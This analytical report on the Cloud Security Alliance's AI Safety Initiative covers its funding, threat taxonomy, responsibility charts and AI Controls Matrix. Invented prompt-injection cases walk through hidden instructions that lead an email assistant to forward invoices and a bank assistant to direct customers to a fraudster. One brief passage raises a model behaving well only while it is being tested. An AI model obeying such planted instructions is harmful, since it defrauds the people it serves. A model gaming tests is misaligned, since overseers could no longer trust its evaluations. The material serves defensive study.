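# John Yeoh and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative

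## John Yeoh, the Cloud Security Alliance and the case for treating AI like cloud

John Yeoh is Chief Scientific Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes guidance on using cloud computing securely. Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power or software from a supplier's data centres instead of owning the machines. CSA also runs assurance programmes, in which suppliers publish evidence of how well they protect their customers. In December 2023 it extended this work to artificial intelligence by launching the AI Safety Initiative, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. The initiative is made up of working groups on AI security, governance and risk.

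The initiative is based on an argument Yeoh has made publicly, that AI raises much the same security questions as cloud did, so the methods the industry developed for cloud are a good place to start. Volunteers and CSA staff write most of the organisation's papers in committee, and Yeoh's own views appear in only a few talks and quotations. The wider argument is therefore at least as much CSA's as his.

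### Yeoh's career

Yeoh has worked on CSA's research since 2011. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *John Yeoh* profile, he helped found its groups on the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections), Software Defined Perimeter (a way of hiding servers from anyone who has not proved their identity) and Security as a Service (security tools that a supplier runs remotely). Much of that work concerns how far to trust equipment and software outside an organisation, and a company that sends its data to someone else's AI model faces a similar problem.

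He later became Global Vice President of Research, and still held that title in May 2024, when BizTech Magazine published *RSA 2024* (2024), its report from a security conference that month. He became Chief Scientific Officer between then and the autumn of 2025, when CSA credited him under the new title for its survey report, *The State of Cloud and AI Security 2025* (2025). Under his earlier title, Shared Assessments' *John Yeoh* page listed the Internet of Things, blockchain and quantum computing among his next-generation fields. Its later version, under his new title, puts generative AI first and lists him on technology committees at the US standards agency NIST and the international standards body ISO.

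### How CSA produces its papers, and who pays

Jim Reavis, now CSA's chief executive, and Nils Puhlmann outlined the organisation's mission at a security practitioners' forum in November 2008. According to Zscaler, a founding member, the two then recruited dozens of volunteers to write and review a first white paper for the 2009 RSA Conference, the industry's large annual meeting in San Francisco. CSA still works roughly this way. According to CSA's *Research Volunteers Q&A*, anyone can join a working group for free, and the groups typically meet online twice a month for about an hour.

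A paper starts as a proposal, which CSA staff and the relevant working group vet. Advisory groups then approve a plan, volunteers write a draft, and the draft goes through internal review before CSA opens it to public comment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026) allows one to four months for each of the first two stages, four to twelve for drafting and one to three for review. With a month for production, a paper takes between eight months and two years. That pace suited cloud standards better than it suits AI, because a system described in the first draft may be out of date by publication.

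CSA gives most of this research away, so the money has to come from elsewhere. Siviq's *Cloud Security Alliance*, a digest of the organisation's US tax return for 2024, makes it possible to set each activity's income against its cost:

| Activity | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | $4.52 million | $2.58 million |
| Events and sponsorship of them | $2.42 million | $1.94 million |
| Certificates, training and platform purchases | $1.73 million | $1.14 million |
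| Research publications | $0.08 million | $3.85 million |

CSA had 57 employees and an income of $8.81 million, nearly four-fifths of it from membership fees and event sponsorship. It ended the year with a deficit of about $690,000. Research accounted for about two-fifths of spending and less than 1% of revenue. ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance* page lists CSA as a business league for tax purposes, the same category as chambers of commerce.

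Companies that sell cloud and AI products therefore pay for much of the guidance on using them safely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Corporate Membership Agreement* (2026) sets a fee of $9,000 for one class of member and offers training licences, publicity, early access to some research and "a seat where the standards get set." Individuals can join the working groups free, so the fee buys attention and time rather than exclusive entry. A company that can assign paid staff to a volunteer committee still has an advantage over a hospital or school that cannot.

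Under CSA's published process, sponsors of a normal working-group paper come in at the review stage, when a draft already exists. Sponsors of commissioned surveys can be involved earlier. Google Cloud commissioned and paid for a 2023 survey of 2,486 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions, while CSA's analysts did the analysis, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Plan to Adopt Artificial Intelligence (AI) Solutions* (2024). CSA disclosed the arrangement, and nothing in it suggests that Google altered a result. But helping to choose the questions gave Google some influence over what the survey could find, and Google was by then also a partner in the AI Safety Initiative.

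### The launch of the AI Safety Initiative

The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced the initiative on 12 December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Besides the five companies, it named experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA's director at the time, Jen Easterly, endorsed the initiative, saying that partnerships of this kind could reduce the risk of misuse by spreading good practice. The announcement gave CISA no role in running the initiative.

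Four working groups would carry out the work: AI Technology and Risk, AI Governance and Compliance, AI Controls, and AI Organizational Responsibilities. Meeting schedules on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page show that the first of them had already met on 30 October 2023 and the governance group on 16 November.

CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants, a figure that Redmondmag's *AI Safety Initiative Formed by the Cloud Security Alliance* (2023) repeated the same day. The figure measures interest more than work, because CSA tells volunteers that they may spend fifteen minutes reviewing a nearly finished document or just listen in.

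The initiative's page listed four aims. CSA would publish free best practices, beginning with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It would give customers the confidence to adopt AI faster, complement government assurance programmes with "a healthy degree of industry self-regulation", and look ahead to the ethical and social effects of more advanced systems. The aim of faster adoption sets CSA apart from groups that want AI development to slow down. Reavis favoured building safeguards while organisations adopted AI, because he expected that regular practice with today's models would leave them better prepared for stronger ones.

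The initiative's main public representatives were Reavis, who spoke for it as chief executive, and Caleb Sima, who chaired it. In *The AI Episode* of the podcast Cloud Security Today, Chiodi introduced Sima as a former chief security officer of the trading company Robinhood and a former security executive at Databricks, a data company. Heads of security also supplied the supporting statements from Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI in the launch announcement, which suggests that by safety the partners largely meant security.

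Yeoh's role is harder to establish. He ran CSA's research at the time, and CSA's published process requires its research department to approve a paper before release, so he very probably had some oversight of what the groups produced. This is an inference from his position, as his name does not appear in the launch announcement or in the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announcement of an industry award for the initiative, where Reavis spoke for the team. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group* page lists two CSA research analysts and several outside co-chairs as leaders, but not Yeoh. His CSA profile does not mention the initiative.

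In March 2026, IT Brief New Zealand's *Cloud Security Alliance launches CSAI for agentic AI* (2026) reported that CSA had launched a non-profit, the CSAI Foundation, to take on work that had grown out of the initiative.

### Security, safety and alignment

The initiative is named for safety, but most of its founders' experience was in security. People often use the two words interchangeably, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes the result as conceptual confusion across the field.

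Three months after the launch, Ken Huang, co-chair of two of the working groups, tried to distinguish AI safety from AI security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Huang (2024) wrote that AI security protects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means outsiders should not be able to read restricted information, tamper with the data or the model, or take the service offline. Stealing a copy of a model, for example, is a security problem, as is slipping false examples into its training data.

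Huang uses the term "AI safety" much more broadly, to cover human well-being, ethics and social values. Huang's examples include biased recruitment software, mistaken identifications by facial recognition and self-driving car crashes, none of which requires an attacker. A hiring model with perfect security can still reject qualified people because it learned from a biased record of past decisions.

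Alignment is the narrower question of whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend. Huang considered it central to safety and defined it more ambitiously, as agreement between a system's goals and the best interests of humanity. The two definitions conflict when the makers' intentions are bad. For example, a system that helps its developer defraud customers as intended is aligned by the first definition but not by Huang's. Huang also doubted that people could agree on the ethical principles involved, and suggested blockchain-based voting on shared values as one possible answer, but did not explain how it would change a model's behaviour.

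Huang, a co-chair, offered these definitions as a personal view, but was clear that the initiative would begin with security and cover safety as well in the long run. Huang considered security more settled because it already had agreed terms and categories, which safety lacked. Starting with security made practical sense for an organisation that writes checklists, because checklists need agreed terms. It also meant that the initiative's early output would be most useful for problems with an identifiable intruder.

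### What Yeoh has argued

Yeoh's first recorded public discussion of the subject in CSA's AI work was in a 2023 webinar, *ChatGPT Security Implications*, which covered the chatbot's likely effect on cloud services and the security industry. CSA published a paper on that topic the same year. Yeoh shared the panel with Aaron Bregg of the health system Corewell Health, the consultant Eric Cohen and Lars Ruddigkeit of Microsoft. The only surviving written record is an abstract that lists the topics but none of the panellists' answers, so it contains little evidence of what Yeoh thought.

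At the RSA Conference in May 2024, Yeoh told BizTech Magazine that security teams would ask "a lot of the same questions" about AI that they had asked about cloud a decade or so earlier. Those questions concern who can reach a system, what happens to the data in it, and how its owners have configured it. According to Yeoh, AI complicates these questions but doesn't much change what a security team has to watch.

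He gave two examples. The first was machine identity, meaning the accounts and digital keys that software uses to log in to other software. Yeoh estimated that organisations have ten or twenty of these for every human, and he expected AI to add more, since an AI tool that fetches files or updates records needs its own credentials. A thief could use any of them to break in. The ratio is his rule of thumb, but the argument depends only on the number rising.

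His second example was data control. Companies would adapt a large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) to their own data, run it in their own environment, and then have to govern "what goes in and what goes out". A bank that trains a model on its correspondence risks including confidential letters in the training data and having the model later repeat them to the wrong person.

Others at the conference took a gloomier view of cloud's history. Akiba Saeedi of IBM wanted to ensure that "what happened with cloud doesn't happen with AI", meaning years of rushed adoption with security added afterwards. IBM and Amazon Web Services, which both sell security services, had surveyed more than 2,300 executives and reported that only 24% of generative AI projects had security built in. Her warning is compatible with using cloud as a model for AI if the cloud security tools were sound but came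 late.

### The cloud argument, step by step

Neither Yeoh nor Reavis has laid out the case formally, but their statements and CSA's documents together form the following argument. Organisations mostly adopt AI as a cloud service, and the industry made cloud trustworthy through shared responsibility, common controls and public assurance, so the same tools should work for AI.

The first premise is mainly Reavis's. At the time of the launch, he regarded generative AI and cloud computing as tightly coupled because a cloud interface had put the models within anyone's reach. This describes a company that subscribes to a chatbot better than it describes the company in Yeoh's example, which adapts a model and runs it on its own systems. CSA's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 professionals found that 82% of organisations had some kind of hybrid infrastructure, combining their own machines with rented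 ones, and that over half were deploying AI. The figures don't show how much of that AI runs on each kind of machine. Reavis partly addressed the case of companies with their own models by comparing the choice between a public model and a company's own to the older choice between public and private cloud.

The second premise comes from CSA as an institution, which described itself at the launch as the leader of "the trusted cloud ecosystem". The premise has three parts. Shared responsibility is the rule that the provider secures some layers of a service and the customer secures the rest. With rented storage, for example, the provider secures the building, hardware and underlying software, and the customer decides who may open which files. Common controls are a single list of security requirements that every provider can answer, so customers don't each have to write their own. Public assurance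 means that providers publish their answers, and sometimes an outside auditor's findings, where buyers can compare them. CSA has since built AI versions of the last two, the AI Controls Matrix and the STAR for AI registry.

Yeoh was measured about how trustworthy cloud had become. In June 2022, when the Cloud Security Alliance published its list of top cloud threats, he found it "concerning that there are still significant challenges" in securing the interfaces through which people and programs use cloud services. In April 2025 the CSA published case studies of eight real incidents, including one at a multinational carmaker and one at a cybersecurity company. IT Brief Australia's *Cloud Security Alliance report urges new defences for cloud* reported that the CSA's working group had matched each breach to relevant entries in the Cloud Controls Matrix, its existing list of cloud controls. This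 suggests that the list covered the right problems but was not applied well. In the 2025 survey, 59% of organisations still named insecure identities and risky permissions as the top threat to their cloud infrastructure.

None of this refutes the premise. Businesses moved a great deal of sensitive work to the cloud, and shared responsibility gave them a workable way to write contracts and assign blame. But the premise depends on whether organisations that adopted CSA's tools suffered fewer attacks than those that did not, and eight selected breaches and an opinion survey cannot show that. It is easier to show that businesses came to trust the cloud than that it became safe enough to deserve that trust, or that CSA's tools were the cause.

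Yeoh's remarks at the RSA Conference support the conclusion most directly. Two invented cases show how far it holds.

Suppose a company lets a support chatbot look up customer records. A developer gives the chatbot a key to the whole customer database, although it only needs one record at a time. An attacker finds the key in carelessly published code and copies everything. The cloud method works almost unchanged here. The provider is responsible for the database software and the data centre, and the company is responsible for the key and what it gives access to. The familiar remedies are to narrow the key's permissions, replace it regularly, keep it out of published code and raise an alarm when someone downloads thousands of records at once. An auditor can check all of these by reading settings and logs. The incident combines Yeoh's machine identity and data control problems, and the presence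 of AI hardly matters to it.

Now suppose the company gives an AI assistant access to its employees' email. An outsider sends in a document with a line of white text on a white background, which tells the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the document, the assistant reads the hidden line, follows it and sends the invoices. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the employee's request and the document's contents as the same kind of text. Training can teach the model to tell instructions from text it should only read most of the time, but that is a learned tendency, and a cleverly worded line may get past it.

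In this second case, nobody stole a password, and every access check passed because the assistant had permission to open the document and send email. Responsibility is also hard to divide. The developer built a model that follows instructions, the company connected it to a mailbox, and a stranger wrote the text. Shared responsibility depends on a boundary between the provider's layers and the customer's, but this failure arises from the combination of the model's behavior and the company's decision.

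Cloud controls still limit the damage. The company could block the assistant from emailing outside addresses or have an employee approve each message, and either measure would have kept the invoices inside the company. Both limit what a deceived model can do, but neither makes it harder to deceive. To measure how easily the model is deceived, the company has to test its behaviour, and the resulting failure rate covers only the attacks the testers tried. This is much less conclusive than an auditor's inspection of a database key.

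Yeoh's claim that AI changes little about what security teams monitor is therefore right for the database. It is doubtful for the document, because someone has to monitor how the model interprets what it reads as well as who logs in. Prompt injection at least involves an attacker, but if a model pursues the wrong goal without outside interference, there is no intruder to shut out or stolen key to cancel. Huang said the initiative would reach that part of the field later.

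## Naming AI threats and assigning responsibility for them

CSA's first paper on generative AI, published before the AI Safety Initiative existed, mostly described what could go wrong. By early 2025 CSA's working groups had agreed on names for the threats, drawn up charts of who should handle each task and designed forms for recording risks. Yeoh is not credited on the ChatGPT paper, the threats taxonomy, the first paper on responsibilities or the risk management framework, but he is listed as a contributor to the first of two surveys that CSA ran with Google Cloud.

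### The ChatGPT paper

In January 2023, CSA's chief executive, Reavis (2023), proposed a paper in *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity*. It would cover how attackers and defenders could use ChatGPT, how someone could attack it directly, and how a business could use it safely. He had ChatGPT write a first version. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) released a draft on 24 April 2023 and the final version, *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023), on 2 August. Kurt Seifried and Sean Heide of CSA and Vishwas Manral, founder of the security company Precize, head its list of nine contributors.

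Each question had a practical example behind it:

- **Use by defenders.** Microsoft announced Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, four months after ChatGPT's release.
- **Use by attackers.** Reavis recalled a 2021 demonstration in which researchers from Singapore's government used rented AI to improve phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. He named the system as ChatGPT, but OpenAI only released that in November 2022, so the researchers must have used an earlier model.
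- **Attacks on the model.** A stranger could tell a company's chatbot to list the internal systems it can reach.
- **Safe business use.** A company could set a policy that keeps personal information out of the chatbot and train its staff to follow it.

The draft's other advice to businesses was to restrict access, encrypt connections, monitor use, encourage staff to report problems and keep up with the field. This was sensible but didn't specify who in the company should do any of it. The contributors left detailed usage policies to a later paper.

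OODA Loop's *The Cybersecurity Implications of ChatGPT* (2023) reprinted long extracts from the paper within days and praised its conclusion as "up to the minute, strident, confident, informative". OODA Loop was hardly neutral, as it said it had vetted the paper through an earlier podcast interview with Paul Kurtz, who sat on CSA's board.

### A common vocabulary for threats

The initiative's working groups needed to use the same words for the same problems. *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy*, which CSA released on 10 June 2024, was meant to provide those words. Its lead authors were Siah Burke, Marco Capotondi, Daniele Catteddu and Ken Huang.

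They began with what an organisation has to protect, which they divided into five classes of asset:

- data, from training examples to logs
- the cloud environment in which the model trains and runs
- the model itself
- "orchestrated services", meaning supporting software such as filters, plug-ins and agents
- the AI applications that people use

They then divided the life of an AI service into preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, and retirement. Harm could take the form of lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same three properties by which Huang had defined AI security. Nine categories of threat complete the scheme:

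| Threat category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Model manipulation | Inputs that trick the model, including prompt injection |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt or faulty training data |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Leaks of personal or confidential information |
| Model theft | Unauthorised access to a model or copying of it |
| Model failure or malfunctioning | Bugs, hardware faults, operator errors and invented answers |
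| Insecure supply chain | Weaknesses in other firms' components |
| Insecure apps or plugins | Weaknesses in software connected to the model |
| Denial of service | Floods of requests that make the service unavailable |
| Loss of governance or compliance | Breaches of laws, standards or internal policy |

The white text that made an assistant forward invoices is an example of prompt injection. The attack is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the chatbot, and indirect if the model picks them up from a document or web page. The taxonomy is meant to standardise vocabulary, but its section on deployment also uses "prompt injection", its best-known term, for a developer's own practice of adding instructions to guide a model.

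Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from, so that it learns the wrong patterns. This can be hard to undo, and the ChatGPT paper had expressed doubt that anyone could ever remove the effect of bad examples without expensive retraining. Model theft can mean stealing a model's files or asking it enough questions to build an imitation from its answers. Burke and colleagues equated theft with "distillation", although developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

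CSA took most inspiration from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. NIST treats poisoning as a deliberate attack, whereas CSA's definition also includes unintentional errors and biases in the data. CSA's definition is more useful to a company that wants to find bad data whatever its origin, while NIST's is more useful for determining whether someone is attacking the company.

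OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes a top ten of risks for developers who build on language models. Its list overlaps heavily with CSA's, but in 2024 it also included "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires, and "overreliance" on the model's answers. Neither has its own category in CSA's taxonomy. CSA's list includes legal and policy breaches, which are not a separate risk in OWASP's. In a later guide, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, CSA arranged its own advice under OWASP's headings, which suggests that many of its readers already used them.

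None of the nine categories covers a model that pursues goals of its own. The closest is model failure, but the usual remedy for that is to test the system and fix the fault, which doesn't work if a model can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Burke and colleagues listed agents that plan and call other software among the assets but named no threat specific to them. The omission is partly due to their scope, which included safety only as far as it related to cybersecurity. It also reflects when they were writing. Their examples of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt) were GPT-3 and BERT, both already several years old.

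### Who does what

The taxonomy's text refers to a chart of responsibilities that the document does not contain. CSA had published a set of such charts a month earlier, so it assigned the duties before it settled the names of the threats. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) announced the first paper in its series on organisational responsibilities on 6 May 2024, along with papers on AI resilience and regulation. Jerry Huang and Ken Huang were the responsibilities paper's lead authors.

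*AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024) applied shared responsibility to AI by dividing the work among the model's platform, the application built on it and its users. For each task within a company, it proposed a way to measure success, a plan for carrying out and monitoring the task, rules on access, relevant standards and a RACI chart.

RACI stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible people do the work, and the accountable person answers for the result. Others give advice beforehand or hear about the outcome. Four of the paper's rows show how this works:

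| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control access to data | Security teams | Chief information security officer | Data governance bodies, data custodians, IT teams | Operational teams |
| Test a model against attacks | AI testing team | Head of AI development | Security analysts | AI development team |
| Assess a model's risks | Risk management team, data governance committee | Chief risk officer | AI ethics board, legal counsel | Data science teams |
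| Approve a model for use | Project management team | Chief AI officer | Business unit leaders | All AI stakeholders |

Huang and Huang offered the roles as a starting point for companies to adapt, and some need changing. The person accountable for attack testing also runs the team that built the model, and may have a launch date to meet. The approval row doesn't list security, legal or risk staff, who could be included only among the stakeholders informed of the decision, although the accompanying text includes risk managers among the reviewers.

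The proposed measures have a similar weakness. For attack testing, Huang and Huang suggested measuring the percentage of models tested and how often they are tested. A company could score 100% on the first measure even if its models failed every test. For data access, they set a target of less than 0.5% unauthorised incidents a year, but did not say what total the percentage is based on.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) released the second paper on 22 October 2024. It covers governance, risk management, legal compliance and workplace culture, including "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval). The third paper, *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), came out on 28 January 2025 and covers AI tools and applications. Michael Roza, co-chair of CSA's Top Threats group, was one of its lead authors.

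### Recording the risks of a model

A RACI chart can make a risk manager responsible for assessing a model, but the manager still needs a method. CSA proposed one on 23 July 2024 in its *AI Model Risk Management Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024). It adapts the way banks have long managed the risk that a mathematical model gives the wrong answer. Maria Schwenger and Vani Mittal were the lead authors, and the full credits appear in the Chinese edition, *AI 模型风险管理框架* (Schwenger and Mittal, 2025).

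The method uses three kinds of document and a planning exercise. A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, performance and known weaknesses. A data sheet gives more detail on the data, although parts of the framework also use it to describe the model's internal design, so it overlaps with the model card. A risk card describes one thing that could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what to do about it. In scenario planning, a team of technical, legal, business and risk staff works through imagined failures.

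Schwenger and Mittal showed how these fit together with an invented system called Socially Savvy, which flags abusive posts for human moderators:

1. The model card records that the system learned from posts that people had labelled as acceptable or not. A data sheet describes a billion words of text with notes on sarcasm, idiom and cultural differences.
2. From these the team writes a risk card. Biased examples could make the system flag some groups' posts unfairly, with high impact and medium likelihood.
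3. The team then imagines that bias combined with too little human oversight. Users lose trust, accuse the platform of censorship and perhaps sue.
4. The team decides to audit the training data and have a person review every flagged post. It updates the cards and passes its findings to the developers.

The last step makes the process a loop, because each scenario can change the documents that the next one starts from. This step can also expose gaps in the remedies. For example, reviewing every flagged post would catch unfair flags but not abusive posts that the system missed.

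Schwenger and Mittal acknowledged the framework's limits. Cards go out of date, and their accuracy depends on whoever fills them in. Rare disasters are hard to quantify, and planners can only prepare for what they imagine. For behaviour nobody foresaw, Schwenger and Mittal recommended monitoring and the ability to intervene or shut the system down. This is the closest the framework comes to addressing loss of control. They treated the off switch as a precaution and did not discuss whether a system might interfere with it.

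### From principles to laws

The Cloud Security Alliance's paper on regulation, *Principles to Practice* (5 May 2024), came from the initiative's governance group. It reviews existing laws and their effect on how organisations develop, deploy and use AI. Privacy is the clearest example of a principle already backed by law, through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's consumer privacy acts. The group considered these laws a foundation that lacked specific guidance on AI. For instance, the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but it doesn't explain how a company should honour that right once a model has been trained on the data.

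Principles are easy to mistranslate into legal duties. Huang and Huang, for example, wrongly wrote that the GDPR requires explicit consent before an organisation processes personal data. Consent is only one of several legal grounds; a bank can process a customer's payments because it has a contract to do so.

The law has also changed since the 2024 paper, so a company that still relies on the paper needs to check each law again. Huang and Huang called President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI an essential reference. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, on 23 January, signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Later that year, California adopted rules on automated decisions under its privacy law, which filled part of the gap the governance group had identified. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and according to the *AI Governance Handbook*,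 the EU's Council and Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to simplify the Act's rules.

### A bank's customer assistant

Suppose a bank adds an assistant to its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The bank built the assistant on a model that it rents from another firm. Its model card will have gaps, because, as Schwenger and Mittal noted, outsiders usually learn much less about a proprietary model than about an open one. The bank knows its own data and software better, and can begin with a risk card about those:

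| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Model manipulation, by indirect prompt injection |
| Description | A stranger hides an instruction in the message attached to a payment, and the assistant obeys it |
| Impact | Customers lose money to fraud, and the bank pays compensation and loses trust |
| Severity | High |
| Likelihood | Medium |
| Mitigation | Remove phone numbers and links from payment messages before the model reads them |

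The planning team turns this into a scenario. A fraudster sends thousands of customers one cent each, with a message saying their account is locked and they must call a certain number. Some customers ask the assistant what the payment is for. The assistant treats the message as an instruction and tells them, inside the bank's own app, to call the fraudster.

When the team tries this on a test version, the filter removes phone numbers written in digits but misses one spelled out in words. The team adds a stricter rule to the risk card, so that the assistant can show only phone numbers from the bank's own list. It also realises that the supplier could replace the model at any time, which would make the test results out of date. The model card therefore has to record which version the team tested, and someone has to repeat the tests after every change:

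| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for hidden instructions before launch and after every model change | AI testing team | Chief information security officer | Fraud team, legal team, model supplier | Chief risk officer, customer service |

This row makes the security chief accountable instead of the head of AI development, whom Huang and Huang's version names, so the person who answers for the tests is not the one under pressure to launch. It also includes the supplier, while nearly all of Huang and Huang's roles are jobs within one company. An internal chart cannot bind another firm, so the bank's lawyers would have to write the supplier's duty to give notice of model changes into the contract.

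### The Google Cloud surveys

CSA's main evidence on how many companies do this kind of work, and whether it helps, is two surveys that Google Cloud paid for. Baron (2024) analysed the 2,486 responses to the first, from November 2023, in *State of AI and Security Survey Report*. In that survey, 63% of respondents expected AI to improve their organisation's security, and 55% of organisations planned to adopt generative AI within a year. 52% of executives said they were very familiar with the technology, compared with 11% of staff.

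These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but Baron's suspicion in the report that respondents might be overconfident about their own work still matters. While 82% rated their organisation's cybersecurity as moderately or highly mature, only 12% said their organisation had no difficulty investigating and responding to threats in time.

The current survey also relies on self-reporting by organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports the answers of 300 IT and security professionals surveyed in summer 2025. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. In the same three groups, 70%, 43% and 39% had tested AI for security work.

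Some of these gaps are probably real. CSA's announcement does not give the size of each group, but if the 300 respondents were evenly divided, the 21-point gap between 46% and 25% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The difference between 43% and 39% could easily be due to chance.

It is much less clear that governance explains the gaps. Large companies may have more lawyers to write policies and more engineers to try out agents. A company may also write its policy because it has already adopted agents. CSA would need to compare governance with other predictors, such as size, budget and industry, to call it the "strongest", and the announcement contains no such comparison.

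The survey's questions also measure readiness largely by how much AI an organisation uses or has tried, but an organisation that adopts agents early might be either well prepared or reckless. Google Cloud, which again helped to write the questions, sells AI services, and CSA sells training in how to govern them, so both benefit from the message that good governance goes with faster adoption. A better test would follow similar companies with and without mature governance over several years and compare how many AI incidents they had.

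The survey is more informative about what worries security staff. Data exposure was the top concern for 52% of respondents, damage to a model's integrity for 12% and data poisoning for 10%. CSA took this as a sign that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of privacy and overlook newer threats. That may be right, but leaks are also familiar and have obvious consequences, and respondents may have ranked them first because they expect leaks to happen more often.

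## Controls, audits and credentials for AI

The bank's risk card and chart of duties stay inside the bank, so outsiders can't tell whether the bank follows them. To make such duties visible, CSA rewrites each one as a control objective, a security result that an organisation must achieve and others can check. It then turns the objectives into a questionnaire, and organisations publish their answers in a public registry.

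### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2025) released the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of control objectives, on 10 July 2025. Catteddu (2025) explained in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* that the AICM was developed from the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), an older list that CSA had matched against real cloud breaches. Catteddu is CSA's chief technology officer and was a lead author of its threats taxonomy.

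The first version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Seventeen of the domains come from the CCM, one under a new name, and cover familiar matters such as encryption, data centres and staff. The eighteenth, Model Security, is specific to AI. CSA also added AI controls to the other domains. One of these controls requires security boundaries around AI agents. A company that already meets the CCM therefore has a head start, as Yeoh's comparison between AI and cloud suggests.

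The AICM is a spreadsheet. It labels each objective by type (AI, cloud or both), layer of technology, stage in the service's life and threat, using the nine categories from CSA's taxonomy. Another label shows who owns the objective, meaning who has to carry it out. There are five possible owners, which CSA defines in documents such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026):

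| Role | What it does | Who it is in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The firm that rents its model to the bank |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs platforms that connect and manage models | Any supplier of software between the model and the app |
| Application provider | Builds AI applications for end users | The bank |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure | The company whose data centres the bank uses |
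| AI customer | Uses AI services that others provide | The bank again, as a client of the model's supplier |

Unlike most of the 2024 RACI charts, the AICM also assigns duties to the bank's supplier, although only a contract can make them binding.

### What changed in version 1.1

CSA released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives and 320 questions, and CSA aligned the wording with the latest CCM (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*).

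Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* listed a new Model Security domain among the changes. The domain was already in version 1.0, as Bregkou noted. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, an independent review of that version, included it in a list of all 18 domains. Bregkou described the domain under the heading "What's New", which may explain the mistake. The domain has 13 controls, covering risks such as poisoning, unauthorised access and theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers). Bregkou did not say which domains gained the four extra objectives, so Model Security may have changed in detail.

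The update also completed a set of comparisons with other frameworks. For each of the 247 objectives, CSA recorded whether the other framework has a full equivalent, a partial one or none:

| Framework | Full equivalent | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, the German government's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
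| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Although 59% of the AICM has a full equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001, a company that meets the AICM has not necessarily met 59% of ISO/IEC 42001. The same limit applies to the figures for the EU AI Act. Bregkou reasonably attributed many of the missing equivalents to the Act's lack of provisions on ordinary infrastructure, such as data centres and encryption. But a company worried about breaking the law needs to start from each legal duty and look for a control that satisfies it. Catteddu promised comparisons in that direction in 2025. Without one, a company can use the AICM to organise its compliance work but can't treat it as proof of compliance.

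### The bank fills in the questionnaire

The bank's assistant was vulnerable to instructions hidden in payment messages. The closest AICM control is AIS-09, Input Validation, which requires an organisation to check inputs for hostile patterns and unwanted behaviour, and to filter, change or block them where necessary.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) holds an application provider responsible for controls in the products it develops. A bank that builds an assistant therefore owns AIS-09 for that assistant, even if another firm's model reads the messages. The model's supplier may have its own duties under the same control, but the bank can't transfer its responsibility to the supplier.

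The questionnaire, called the AI-CAIQ, asks yes-or-no questions and expects companies to explain their answers. Suppose the relevant question is whether the bank screens inputs for hostile content. A candid answer might look like this:

| Part of the answer | Draft |
|---|---|
| Answer | Yes, with a minor gap |
| What the bank does | A filter removes phone numbers and links from payment messages before the model reads them. A team tests for hidden instructions before launch and after every model change. |
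| Known gap | The filter misses some phone numbers spelled out in words. |
| Plan | The bank will extend the filter by 31 March. Until then, the assistant can show only phone numbers from the bank's own list. |
| Supplier's part | The supplier gives notice before it changes the model. |

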